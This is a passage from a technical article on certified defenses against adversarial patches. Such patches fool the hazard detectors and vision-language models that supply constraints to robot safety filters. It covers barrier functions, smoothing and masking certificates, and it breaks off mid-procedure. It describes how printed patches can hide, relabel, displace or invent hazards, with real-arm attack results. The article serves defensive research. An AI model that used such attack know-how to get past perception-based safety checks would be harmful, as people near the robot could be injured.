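# Certified Patch Defenses for Hazard Detection in Robot Safety Filters

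## How detected hazards become limits on a robot's motion

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each proposed command against safety constraints and changes any command that would break one. Many filters rely on a barrier function, a function of the robot's state that is non-negative while the robot is safe. The filter limits how fast this function may fall, which provably keeps the robot safe if it starts out safe. Traditionally, an engineer writes the constraints in advance. Newer systems derive them from camera images. An object detector or a vision-language model (a neural network that processes both images and text) finds the hazards, and the filter keeps the robot away from them.

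An attacker can also exploit the camera with an adversarial patch, which is a bounded region of the scene or image whose appearance the attacker chooses freely to mislead a vision model. The simplest kind is a printed sheet left in view. If a patch makes the detector miss a hazard, the filter still solves its problem correctly, but for a scene without the hazard. Certified patch defenses address this with a certificate, which is a proof that a stated property of a model's output holds for every attack within a stated threat model. A robot that steers around detected hazards therefore depends on two proofs, one from control theory about its motion and one from computer vision about its detector.

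### The barrier condition

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) is the standard account of the control side. Let x be the robot's state, for instance its joint angles, and let h(x) be a smooth function that is non-negative exactly on the safe states. The safe set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, under a mild regularity condition, this holds exactly when h never decreases on the boundary of the set, where h = 0.

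Nagumo's condition gives a controller no guidance before it reaches the boundary. Demanding that h never decrease anywhere would be far too strict, since the robot could then never move closer to a hazard, however distant. The modern barrier condition allows some decrease:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. This means h may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. If every state has at least one command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues' main theorem shows that any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks such a command keeps the safe set forward invariant, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. It also shows that if noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the safe set, the same commands drive it back.

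To turn this into a filter, take a robot whose motion obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The barrier condition is then linear in u, and at each control step the filter can solve a small quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The solution is the safe command closest to the proposed command u_cmd. If u_cmd satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

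In a one-dimensional example, a robot drives straight toward a hazard at distance d and must stay at least 0.3 m away, so h = d − 0.3 m. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v. With the linear choice α(h) = γh, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ γh. If γ is 1 per second, the robot may move at most 0.7 m/s when d = 1 m and 0.2 m/s when d = 0.5 m, and it must stop at d = 0.3 m. The quadratic program reduces to taking the smaller of the commanded speed and γh.

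A robot that always drives at this limit follows h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt). Starting 1 m from the hazard, it has about 0.26 m of margin left after one second and 0.03 m after three, and the margin never reaches zero. A real filter updates at intervals, but that does little harm here because, at 45 updates per second, each step uses up 1/45 of the remaining margin.

### From a camera frame to a filtered command

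In the example, someone supplied d. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that works out such quantities from images. Besides distance limits, their filter enforces semantic constraints, which are motion limits that depend on what an object is. For example, a robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a full cup of water.

Each frame is a colour image with a depth value for each pixel. A segmentation network divides the image into objects. CLIP, a network that represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space, then computes a vector for each object's segment. The system gives the object the label from a fixed list whose text vector is closest to the segment's vector. It uses the depth values to turn each segment into a cloud of points in space, then merges the clouds from different viewpoints into one map. This takes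 roughly 50 to 200 frames of a scene in which nothing moves except what the robot moves.

To turn labels into constraints, the system prompts a large language model (GPT-4o) about each object in the map, giving it a description of the scene, the object's name and the name of whatever the gripper is holding. The answers cover which spatial relations are unsafe, whether extra caution is needed near the object, and whether the gripper may rotate. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

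The system turns these words into limits on the robot's motion. For "above", it copies the laptop's points, lifts the copy until it lies outside the robot's workspace, and fits a smooth closed surface (a superquadric) around the original and the copy together. This creates a forbidden column over the laptop. A function g equals 1 on that surface and exceeds 1 outside it, so h = g − 1 is the barrier function. "Caution" changes α. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues replaced α(h) = h² with h²/4, which cuts the permitted rate of approach to a quarter at the same h. The limit on rotation is weaker than the others. The quadratic program includes it as a term to minimize, which makes the program less likely to have no solution but means that the limit is not guaranteed.

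The quadratic program then picks the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones, subject to the semantic constraints and to barrier constraints against collisions with the surroundings, self-collisions, and joint-limit violations. It runs 45 times a second on a Franka FR3, a seven-joint arm.

Brunke and colleagues tested the semantic filter on eight combinations of scene and held object, with five human-steered trajectories for each. Without a filter, the average share of time steps that broke a constraint ranged from 11% to 70%. A filter with only the geometric constraints reduced this share to zero in three combinations and left it between 31% and 65% in the other five. The semantic filter reduced it to zero in all eight. The semantic filter also worked on learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup into a microwave and a pressurised spray can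 onto a stove.

The experiment counted violations only of the constraints that the system had generated from its own map, so the zero counts are strong evidence for the controller but no evidence that the map was right. Brunke and colleagues evaluated the language model separately, on a benchmark of more than 50 constraints. The model found 99% of the correct constraints, and 60% of those it produced were correct, so most of its errors were needless restrictions. They adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with the accuracy on their validation data, so the 99% figure is probably optimistic for new scenes. The benchmark also supplied the objects' names, so it did not test what happens when a label is wrong.

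### What the guarantee takes for granted

Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that barrier-function filters take their constraints as given. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) similarly explain in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that a classical filter needs a formally specified set of failure states before any guarantee applies. In the running example, the theorem guarantees only that d − 0.3 m stays non-negative for the value of d used in the formula. If the true distance differs from that value, the guarantee does not cover the true distance.

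*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption in its theorem. Its system, AEGIS, guards a vision-language-action model, a single network that maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to robot actions. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, a detector draws a box around it, and depth cameras turn the box into an ellipsoid. A barrier-function program then keeps the gripper's ellipsoid away from the obstacle's. The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate and the obstacle's ellipsoid completely encloses it.

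In Hu and colleagues' simulations, which had no attacker, AEGIS avoided all collisions in 77.9% of episodes when the arm could only translate and in 68.9% when it could also rotate. Without the filter, the same policy did so in 18.7% and 17.1%. Although the filter has a no-collision theorem, between a fifth and a third of the filtered episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors: the wrong obstacle, a misplaced box, or a clean-up step that trimmed too many points and left the ellipsoid too small. Some came from parts of the arm that the filter does not constrain.

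How often a system locates obstacles also matters. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Model Already Knows* that vision-language models are too slow for the control loop, so earlier filters identify obstacles only once, at the start of an episode. A mistake at that point lasts until the episode ends. Their own filter locates objects at every step and stops the arm when the quadratic program has no solution, but they list perception error as a limitation because it can cause collisions or needless caution.

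The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the requirements of a safety filter. Some barrier-function designs tolerate a bounded error in the hazard's position, but they must be given the bound. For ordinary sensor noise, the bound can be estimated from data. That estimate may not hold under attack, because an attacker can choose the most harmful error even if it is unlike any in the data.

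### What a patch may do to an image

A proof against such an attacker needs an exact statement of what the attacker can do. Let I be an image of H × W pixels with three colour values each, all between 0 and 1. A mask M is a grid of the same size that contains ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. The defender fixes a set 𝓜 of allowed masks, for example all squares of 64 × 64 pixels at any position. The attacker picks one mask from 𝓜 and an arbitrary pattern p of pixel values, and the camera image becomes

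I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, use essentially this formula for attacks on robots, with a cap on the patch's area. Let A(I) stand for the set of all images that the attacker can produce from I in this way.

This threat model differs from the older one in adversarial machine learning, where the attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount. A patch changes few pixels but can change them by any amount, so a person with a printer can carry out the attack. The definition also doesn't limit what the attacker knows. Because p is arbitrary, A(I) includes the patterns someone would find with full access to the detector's weights and the defense's code.

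The defense does not protect against anything outside A(I), including a second patch, unless 𝓜 allows for it, or a patch larger than the allowed masks. A printed sheet of fixed size can become too large for the masks because it covers more pixels as the robot approaches.

### Hidden, relabelled, displaced and invented hazards

A patch affects the filter only by changing the list of hazards. It can remove a hazard (a hiding attack), change its label, shift its position, or add a hazard that does not exist. The table shows the effects of these changes in the running example, where the controller commands a speed of 1 m/s. In the first four rows, the true hazard is 1 m away.

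| Detector's output | Speed after the filter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 m/s, falling | The robot stays more than 0.3 m away |
| Hazard hidden | 1 m/s | It enters the 0.3 m zone after 0.7 s and hits the hazard after 1 s |
| Hazard relabelled as harmless | 1 m/s, if the limit depended on the label | Same as for a hidden hazard |
| Hazard displaced 0.5 m farther away | 1 m/s, later falling | It hits the hazard at 0.2 m/s |
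| Hazard invented 0.5 m ahead on a clear path | 0.2 m/s, falling | It creeps to a halt in front of nothing |

An attack can injure people if it hides a hazard, relabels it as harmless, or makes it appear farther from the robot, because each change loosens a constraint that should limit the robot's motion. Making the hazard appear closer tightens the constraint and only slows the robot down.

The harm from a false label depends on the system's design. Brunke and colleagues' system derives collision constraints from point clouds and semantic constraints from labels. If a patch changed the label "laptop" to "book", the arm would still avoid hitting the laptop, but the language model might no longer generate the constraint against carrying water over it. If the patch instead made the segmentation network merge the laptop with the table, it could disrupt both kinds of constraint.

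An invented hazard usually only delays the robot, but there are two exceptions. First, the barrier condition drives a robot back into the safe set whenever h is negative. If a hazard appears to stand 0.1 m ahead, then h = −0.2 m, and the filter commands a retreat at 0.2 m/s or more, toward whatever is behind the robot. The retreat is dangerous if the detector has missed a person there. Second, a system that tracks a single obstacle can lose the real one. In AEGIS, the vision-language model names one object, and the system keeps only the most confident of the boxes that the detector proposes for it. A patch that attracted a more confident box would therefore make the system discard the real obstacle's box.

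### A printed patch in front of a real arm

Such patches also work outside simulation. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed an 18 × 18 cm printed sheet in a robot arm's workspace, roughly facing an overhead camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of runs without the patch and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58% of runs without the patch and 8% with it.

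The target was OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that issued the commands itself. There was no separate hazard detector or safety filter, and the results were measured in failed tasks, not injuries or collisions. The experiment therefore shows that one printed sheet can badly corrupt a real robot's use of its camera, but not how often such a sheet would defeat a filter. In simulation, Wang and colleagues also mapped where in the image the model's attention fell for each object named in the instruction. With the patch in place, the peaks moved from the objects to the background or to areas beside the patch, which resembles a detector placing a hazard in the wrong location. They caution that attention is only a proxy for how the model locates things.

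### Why a defense needs a proof

Wang and colleagues also tested two simple defenses in simulation. The attack made 81.0% of episodes fail with no defense, 79.2% when they first compressed each image as a JPEG, and 80.2% when they blurred it. Even if blurring had worked, the result would have applied only to the patches tested. A later attacker could blur images while searching for a pattern, and keep searching until one got through.

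Exhaustive testing is infeasible. With 256 brightness levels for each colour value, the number of possible contents for a single 64 × 64 patch at a single position has more than 29,000 digits. A test that samples a few hundred of them, or even a few million, shows how hard it was for the testers to find a harmful pattern, but it gives no bound on the patterns they missed. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a well-known certified defense, earlier heuristic defenses proved fragile against attackers who knew how they worked, which prompted the research on certified ones. A certificate covers all of A(I) through an argument about the structure of the defense, without listing the attacks. The survey *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser's guarantee as holding, on the images it covers, even against attackers who know the whole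 system and adapt to it, as long as they keep to the threat model.

Certificates come in two strengths. Certified recovery guarantees that the defended model still gives the correct output for every image in A(I). PatchCleanser aims to do this for image labels, and it never abstains. Certified alerting is weaker. It guarantees that, for every image in A(I), the defended model either gives the correct output or raises an alert, so a patch that leaves the output correct need not trigger one. Many papers call this property "certified detection", which is confusing when the defended model is itself an object detector.

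If an attacker uses a patch to try to hide the hazard at 1 m, certified recovery keeps the hazard on the list, so the filter applies its limit of 0.7 m/s and the robot keeps working. With certified alerting, the robot may receive only a warning that something is wrong, so it needs a safe response that does not rely on the detector, such as stopping. The attacker then can't cause a collision but can still halt the robot for as long as the patch stays in view. That may be acceptable for an arm at a kitchen counter, but it is worse for a machine that is in danger, or endangers others, when it stands still.

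Both definitions depend on the word "correct", but a barrier-function filter needs more than a correct label. A certificate about labels rules out relabelling. To rule out hiding, it must guarantee that the detector still reports the object. To rule out harmful displacement, it must also bound how far the reported position can move, eventually in metres, the unit of d.

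## Randomized smoothing, and the form of it that covers patches

Randomized smoothing builds a certified classifier out of an ordinary one. The defense runs the ordinary classifier on many altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. An attacker has to change many of the individual answers to change the final one, and the certificate relies on a limit to how many a permitted attack can change. The proof does not depend on the classifier's inner workings, so it applies to networks too large to analyse layer by layer.

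The attacks that the proof covers depend on how the defense alters the copies. Adding random noise to every pixel protects against faint changes spread over the whole image, while hiding most of the image in each copy protects against patches.

### Noisy copies and a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version with noise. Their defended classifier returns the label that the ordinary one gives most often to copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every colour value. Nobody can compute these frequencies exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates them:

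1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many receive the candidate label.
3. From the count, it computes a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability. The bound is too high in at most 0.1% of runs. (Here p is a probability, not a patch's pattern.)
4. If p is above one half, it returns the label and a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

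In its simple form, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1, and 0.999 into about 3.1. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every change to the image with an L2 norm below R. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

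The proof finds the worst case among all networks that give the label with probability p before the image is changed. A change of length r shifts every noisy copy by r. The network whose probability falls most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Its probability of giving the label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is therefore a lower bound for all the networks. This bound stays above one half exactly when r is smaller than R.

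More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% of all images were both correctly labelled and certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% of all images were both correctly labelled and certified at radius 3.

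### Why the radius does not reach a patch

A printed sheet that covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image gives the attacker control of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Each can change by up to 1, as all three values of a pixel do when it goes from black to white, so the L2 norm of the change can reach √3,072, or about 55. With σ = 1 and p = 0.999, the certified radius is about 3.1, which is enough to cover a full change to nine colour values, or three of the sheet's 1,024 pixels.

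Using more noisy copies barely increases the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the confidence bound would be 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius about 3.8σ. A radius of 55 at σ = 1 would require a number of copies with more than 600 digits. The alternative is to raise σ to about 15, but the noise would then be many times larger than the colour values, which lie between 0 and 1.

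A better proof could not close this gap using the same measured probabilities. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every change longer than R, some network has those probabilities but would get a different smoothed label after the change. Gaussian smoothing therefore certifies exactly a ball in the L2 norm, and freely choosing 3,072 values can change an image by far more than the radius of any ball it can certify on a recognisable image.

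### Median smoothing for boxes

A hazard detector returns a list of boxes rather than a single label. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) extended Gaussian smoothing to this kind of output and presented the result as the first certified defense for object detectors. It describes a box by five numbers, the positions of its four edges and its label, and bounds how much an attack can change each one.

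Averaging each number over the noisy copies gives a very weak bound. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and the average position of a box's left edge is pixel 320. If the attacker's L2 budget ε equals σ, the theorem for averages guarantees only that the average stays between about pixel 102 and pixel 538. This range is the same even if the predicted edge is within a pixel of 320 on every noisy copy, because the theorem uses only the average and the limits of the possible values. In the worst case, the attack moves some of the outputs to the far side of the image, and the average shifts more the farther they move.

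The median is much less sensitive to outliers, since each one counts once no matter how far away it is. Chiang and colleagues proved that, under any change with an L2 norm below ε, the median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the outputs on the unchanged image. For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The reasoning is the same as for labels. If 16% of the outputs lie below some pixel, a shift of length σ can raise that share to at most 50%, so the median can't fall below that pixel. If the 16th percentile of the left edge is pixel 318 and the 84th is pixel 323, no change with an L2 norm below σ can move the smoothed edge outside that interval.

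To take a median, the defense must match each box in one noisy copy to the corresponding box in the others, but a detector returns a list of varying length in no fixed order. If a cup appears in only half of the copies, the laptop listed after it is the second entry in some copies and the first in others, and the median for each entry mixes the two objects. Chiang and colleagues divide the boxes into bins by label and by their cell in a 3 × 3 grid, sort each bin by position, and fill the empty places with infinity. The laptop then keeps the same entry whether or not the cup appears. If the upper bound for an entry is infinite, an attack may be able to make the box disappear.

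A box counts as certifiably correct if the upper and lower bounds on its label agree and every box within its coordinate bounds has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the true box. Intersection over union is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the number of true objects. Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the most boxes that the detector could report under any permitted attack.

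Chiang and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, without retraining it. They used 5,000 images from MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes, with 2,000 noisy copies per image, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36. A separate network removed most of the noise before detection. They measured average precision, the usual score for detectors, which summarises precision and recall at several confidence thresholds. Smoothing lowered it from 48.7% to about 32% on clean images. Certified average precision, the lower bound under any permitted attack, was about 4.2%. Without the denoising network, the smoothed detector's average precision was 9.5% on clean images, and its certified average precision was 0.4%.

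The low certified score may understate the detector's real robustness. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector within the L2 budget, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound is probably loose. But the attack was fairly light, with 20 steps and five random samples to estimate each search direction, so a stronger attack might have reduced recall further.

Two further points limit the result's value for a robot. An overlap of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because a box of the right size passes even if it is shifted sideways by almost a third of its width. Bounds on the individual edges would be more useful to a safety filter. More seriously, the certificate covers only L2 changes of up to 0.36, which is less than the change from turning one black pixel white. At the example patch's L2 change of 55, the two percentiles would be indistinguishable from 0 and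 100, and the edge could lie anywhere. Chiang and colleagues listed patch attacks as future work.

Later work has the same limit. *LipSSD* (2026), which hardens a detector by other means and claims no certificate, describes median smoothing as attractive because it bounds boxes and labels directly, but also as limited to L2 changes and hard to deploy where detection must be fast. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) address models with several plausible outputs, such as two paths around an obstacle. An average of the two paths may run into the obstacle. Their method groups the noisy outputs into clusters, discards outliers and averages within each cluster, then bounds the probability that the result lies in one of several small regions. In quadrotor control, it cut the collision rate by 90% compared with earlier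 smoothing. A safety filter could keep the robot away from all of these regions. However, Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on trajectory prediction and flight control, not hazard detection, and their certificate is also for L2 changes.

### Smoothing the answers of a vision-language model

When a vision-language model names the hazards, it outputs text, and it may word the same answer differently for two noisy copies of an image. If each wording counted as a separate label, hardly any would win a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with another model, the oracle, which sorts the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a fixed list of robot commands such as "gripper-open", or groups of answers with the same meaning. The vote and the radius then work as they do for image labels.

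The oracle's mistakes affect the count. If it errs with probability e, and q is the lower bound computed from its verdicts, the corrected bound is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). This is at least q whenever q exceeds one half and e is below one half, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is safe to use without knowing e. Their derivation assumes that the oracle errs equally often in both directions. If it mislabeled harmful answers as harmless more often than the reverse, q could exceed the true probability, and the radius would then be too large.

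Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with prompts that ask for harmful content and images that an attacker might alter to make the model comply. Using 100 noisy copies gave roughly 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half of the radius from 10,000. This matters for a robot because each copy requires another run of a large model. They described the version for robot commands but did not test it.

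The same construction would work with AEGIS, the filter of Hu and colleagues, which asks a vision-language model to name the most critical obstacle, but it would not protect the answer from a printed sheet. At the experiment's noise level, σ = 0.5, the certified radius would be only about 1.6 even if all 10,000 noisy copies gave the same answer.

### Votes from narrow bands

A patch has no effect on a view of the image that excludes the pixels under the patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) builds a certificate on this fact. Its classifier votes on many small pieces of the image, one at a time with the rest hidden, and the certificate is based on how many pieces a patch can touch.

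An earlier defense of theirs kept individual pixels scattered at random, which works poorly against patches. In their example of an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch and four visible pixels, choosing the pixels separately at random gives a 46% chance that at least one falls on the patch. Choosing a single 2 × 2 block lowers the chance to 25%. Neighbouring pixels also give a classifier more information than scattered ones do.

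Levine and Feizi's best results came from vertical bands. For an image w pixels wide, the defense makes w copies, each keeping only a band s pixels wide that starts at a different column. Bands that run past the right edge wrap around to the left. A network trained on such bands classifies each copy, and the label with the most votes wins. The network may abstain on a band that shows nothing useful, or vote for several labels.

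A patch m pixels wide touches a band if the band starts anywhere from s − 1 pixels left of the patch's left edge to the patch's last column. That makes m + s − 1 positions. In the worst case, every touched band had voted for the correct label and now votes for the runner-up. Each such switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so it shrinks the lead by two. The correct label is therefore certain to win if

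lead > 2(m + s − 1)

A lead of exactly this size also suffices if the defense's fixed rule for ties favours the correct label.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) uses images 224 pixels wide and bands of width 19. A patch 32 pixels wide then touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. Suppose 130 bands vote "laptop", 20 vote "book" and the rest are spread over other labels. The lead is 110 votes, and at worst the patch cuts "laptop" to 80 and raises "book" to 70, so "laptop" still wins. If all the other votes had gone to "book", "laptop" would have needed at least 163.

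The patch covers 2% of the pixels but touches 22% of the bands, which is the main weakness of the method. The number of touched bands depends only on the patch's width, so the same certificate also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. Square blocks would lose this extra coverage and require many more classifications. With blocks of 75 × 75 pixels, the patch would touch about the same 22%, but there would be 50,176 blocks to classify.

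The required lead grows as a robot approaches the patch. The values in the table are for a camera at the front of the robot and a sheet that is on the hazard and appears 32 pixels wide from 1 m away.

| Distance to the sheet | Width in the image | Bands touched (of 224) | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 pixels | 50 | More than 100 |
| 0.7 m | 46 pixels | 64 | More than 128 |
| 0.5 m | 64 pixels | 82 | More than 164 |
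| 0.3 m | 107 pixels | 125 | More than 250, which is impossible |

Once the patch appears 95 pixels wide, at a distance of about 0.34 m, even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. The robot in the running example must stop at 0.3 m, so the certificate would fail just before the robot reached that limit. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues more generally that such guarantees rest on assumptions about the patch's size and placement that may not hold in practice. This certificate allows the patch to lie anywhere, so placement matters only if the attacker uses several patches. Two patches, each 32 pixels wide, could together touch 100 bands, so the lead would have to exceed 200 of the 224 votes.

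Levine and Feizi's 2020 certificate was a large improvement over earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their classifier was correct on 83.8% of clean images, and both correct and certified against 5 × 5 patches on 57.6%. The best earlier method, which traced the range of possible values through the network layer by layer, reached 47.8% and 30.3%. On ImageNet, with 42 × 42 patches and bands of width 25, Levine and Feizi's classifier was correct on 44.6% of clean images, and both correct and certified on 13.9%.

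### Better votes from vision transformers

The certificate works with any network that classifies the bands, so a network that classifies narrow bands more accurately gives larger leads and more certified images. Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only after many layers. Most of that computation is wasted when nearly all of the image is blank. Salman and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and compare all the tiles with one another in every layer. A transformer can leave out the hidden tiles, which also saves much of the computing time.

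The table gives their ImageNet results for bands of width 19 and patches covering 2% of the image.

| Network | Millions of parameters | Correct on clean images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 26 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 22 | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 (convolutional) | 126 | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 86 | 69.3% | 38.3% |

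Both transformers beat convolutional networks that have more parameters, so size does not explain the gain. Wider bands also helped. With a width of 37, ViT-B was correct on 73.2% of clean images, compared with 81.8% without any defense, and its certified share stayed at 38.2%. A wider band touches the patch more often, which raises the required lead from 100 to 136 votes, but Salman and colleagues' results suggest that showing the model more of the image adds enough correct votes to make up for this.

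Even the best of these classifiers had no certificate for about six images in ten. A robot that chooses among a short list of objects has an easier task than one with 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, ViT-B reached 90.8% accuracy on clean images and 67.6% certified accuracy against patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which cover 1.6% of the image. But the two datasets differ in more than the number of categories, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much a shorter list would help.

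A robot might also manage with a weaker guarantee than a single correct label. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, certify that the correct label stays among the k labels with the most votes. Earlier methods compared the correct label with each rival separately, as if the attacker could give every vote the patch affects to all the rivals at once. Their method, CostCert, computes the smallest total number of votes the attacker would need to raise enough rivals above the correct label to push it out of the top k, and checks whether the patch can affect that many.

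For example, a patch 96 pixels wide touches 114 of the 224 bands. If every band originally votes for "laptop", the attacker can change 114 votes but not the other 110. Those 114 votes can lift one rival past 110 but not two, so "laptop" can lose first place but stays in the top two. At this patch size, Zhou and colleagues report certified accuracy of up to 57.3% on their benchmarks, compared with zero for the earlier method PatchGuard. A filter with semantic constraints could apply the limits for all k labels at once, though this would make it somewhat more cautious than necessary. According to Zhou and colleagues, masking, the main alternative to voting, cannot provide this kind of certificate because its proof requires all the masked copies to agree on one label.

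All of these band classifiers assign one label to a whole image. They rule out a false label for a picture of one object, but they do not locate the object, and a scene with a laptop, a cup and a person has no single correct label.

### Certificates that can fail by chance

A Gaussian or median certificate depends on a random sample. *Position* (2025) describes smoothing certificates as Monte Carlo estimates with confidence bounds at a chosen level. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, that level allows a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large. This chance is negligible for one photograph, but errors accumulate when a camera runs continuously. A robot that certified ten frames a second would process 36,000 an hour, and on average up to 36 of its certificates could be wrong, with no indication of which ones.

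A stricter level is practical. To keep the chance of any wrong certificate in an hour below 0.1%, the robot would need a failure probability of about 1 in 36 million per frame. If all the noisy copies agree, getting the same radius at that level takes about 2.5 times as many copies. Chiang and colleagues already allowed a failure probability of only 1 in 100,000 for each bound. Each box has ten bounds, two for each of its five numbers, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 1 in 10,000.

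Abstention is harder to remove. The certificate describes an ideal classifier that uses each label's exact probability under noise, but the robot can only estimate these probabilities from a sample. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can lower the correct label's probability to just above one half, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the sampled classifier will then often abstain. Except with the set failure probability, it still returns the correct label or abstains, but this is certified alerting rather than certified recovery. Even without an attack, the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies per prediction.

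Band voting has no sampling error because the defense can classify every band. An image 224 pixels wide has only 224 of them. The earlier defense based on scattered pixels had to estimate its votes, since there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from an image of 784. With band voting, if the lead is large enough, the label holds for every patch within the threat model. Exact counts also certify more images, because a confidence bound always subtracts a margin for error from the lead. On CIFAR-10, with each method at its best band width and one vote per band, Levine and Feizi certified 50.4% of images by sampling bands at random and 57.4% by counting all of them.

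## Masking defenses for image labels

Masking defenses blank out one block of the image and leave the rest visible, whereas band voting shows the classifier only one narrow strip at a time. If the block covers the whole patch, no attacker-controlled pixels remain and most of the scene is still visible, so the classifier usually gives the right label. The patch's location is unknown, so the defense must try blocks all over the image and then determine which label to trust.

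### Masks for every patch position

A covering mask set is a fixed set of masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch wherever the threat model allows it to be. Here, a mask is a square that the defense blanks out, not a region that the threat model lets the attacker alter. The most obvious set has one patch-sized mask for each possible patch position. For a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, that means 193 × 193 = 37,249 masks, each requiring its own classification. Larger masks can be spaced further apart, so the defense needs fewer of them.

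Take a single row of pixels, a patch P pixels wide, and masks M pixels wide that start every s pixels. The first mask hides pixels 0 to M − 1, and the second starts at pixel s. The hardest patch for the first mask is one that starts at pixel s − 1, just too early for the second mask. It ends at pixel s + P − 2, so the first mask hides it if s + P − 2 ≤ M − 1. This gives the covering condition:

P ≤ M − s + 1

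The same condition applies to columns. *PatchCleanser* starts from the number of masks that the defender's computing resources allow. With k masks in each direction on an image n pixels wide, it sets the stride s = (n − P + 1)/k, rounded up, and the mask width M = P + s − 1. For n = 224, P = 32 and k = 6, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the image's edge. Six positions in each direction make 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image.

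Using fewer masks means each one must be larger. With two in each direction, there are four masks, each 128 pixels wide and covering a third of the image. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, reducing the number of masks from 36 to four lowered PatchCleanser's clean accuracy only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but its certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

### Two rounds of masking

A majority vote among the 36 masked copies would be useless, because almost every patch position lies under exactly one of the 36 masks. The attacker may control the answers for the other 35 copies. PatchCleanser finds the trustworthy answer by adding a second mask:

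1. It classifies the 36 copies with one mask each. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
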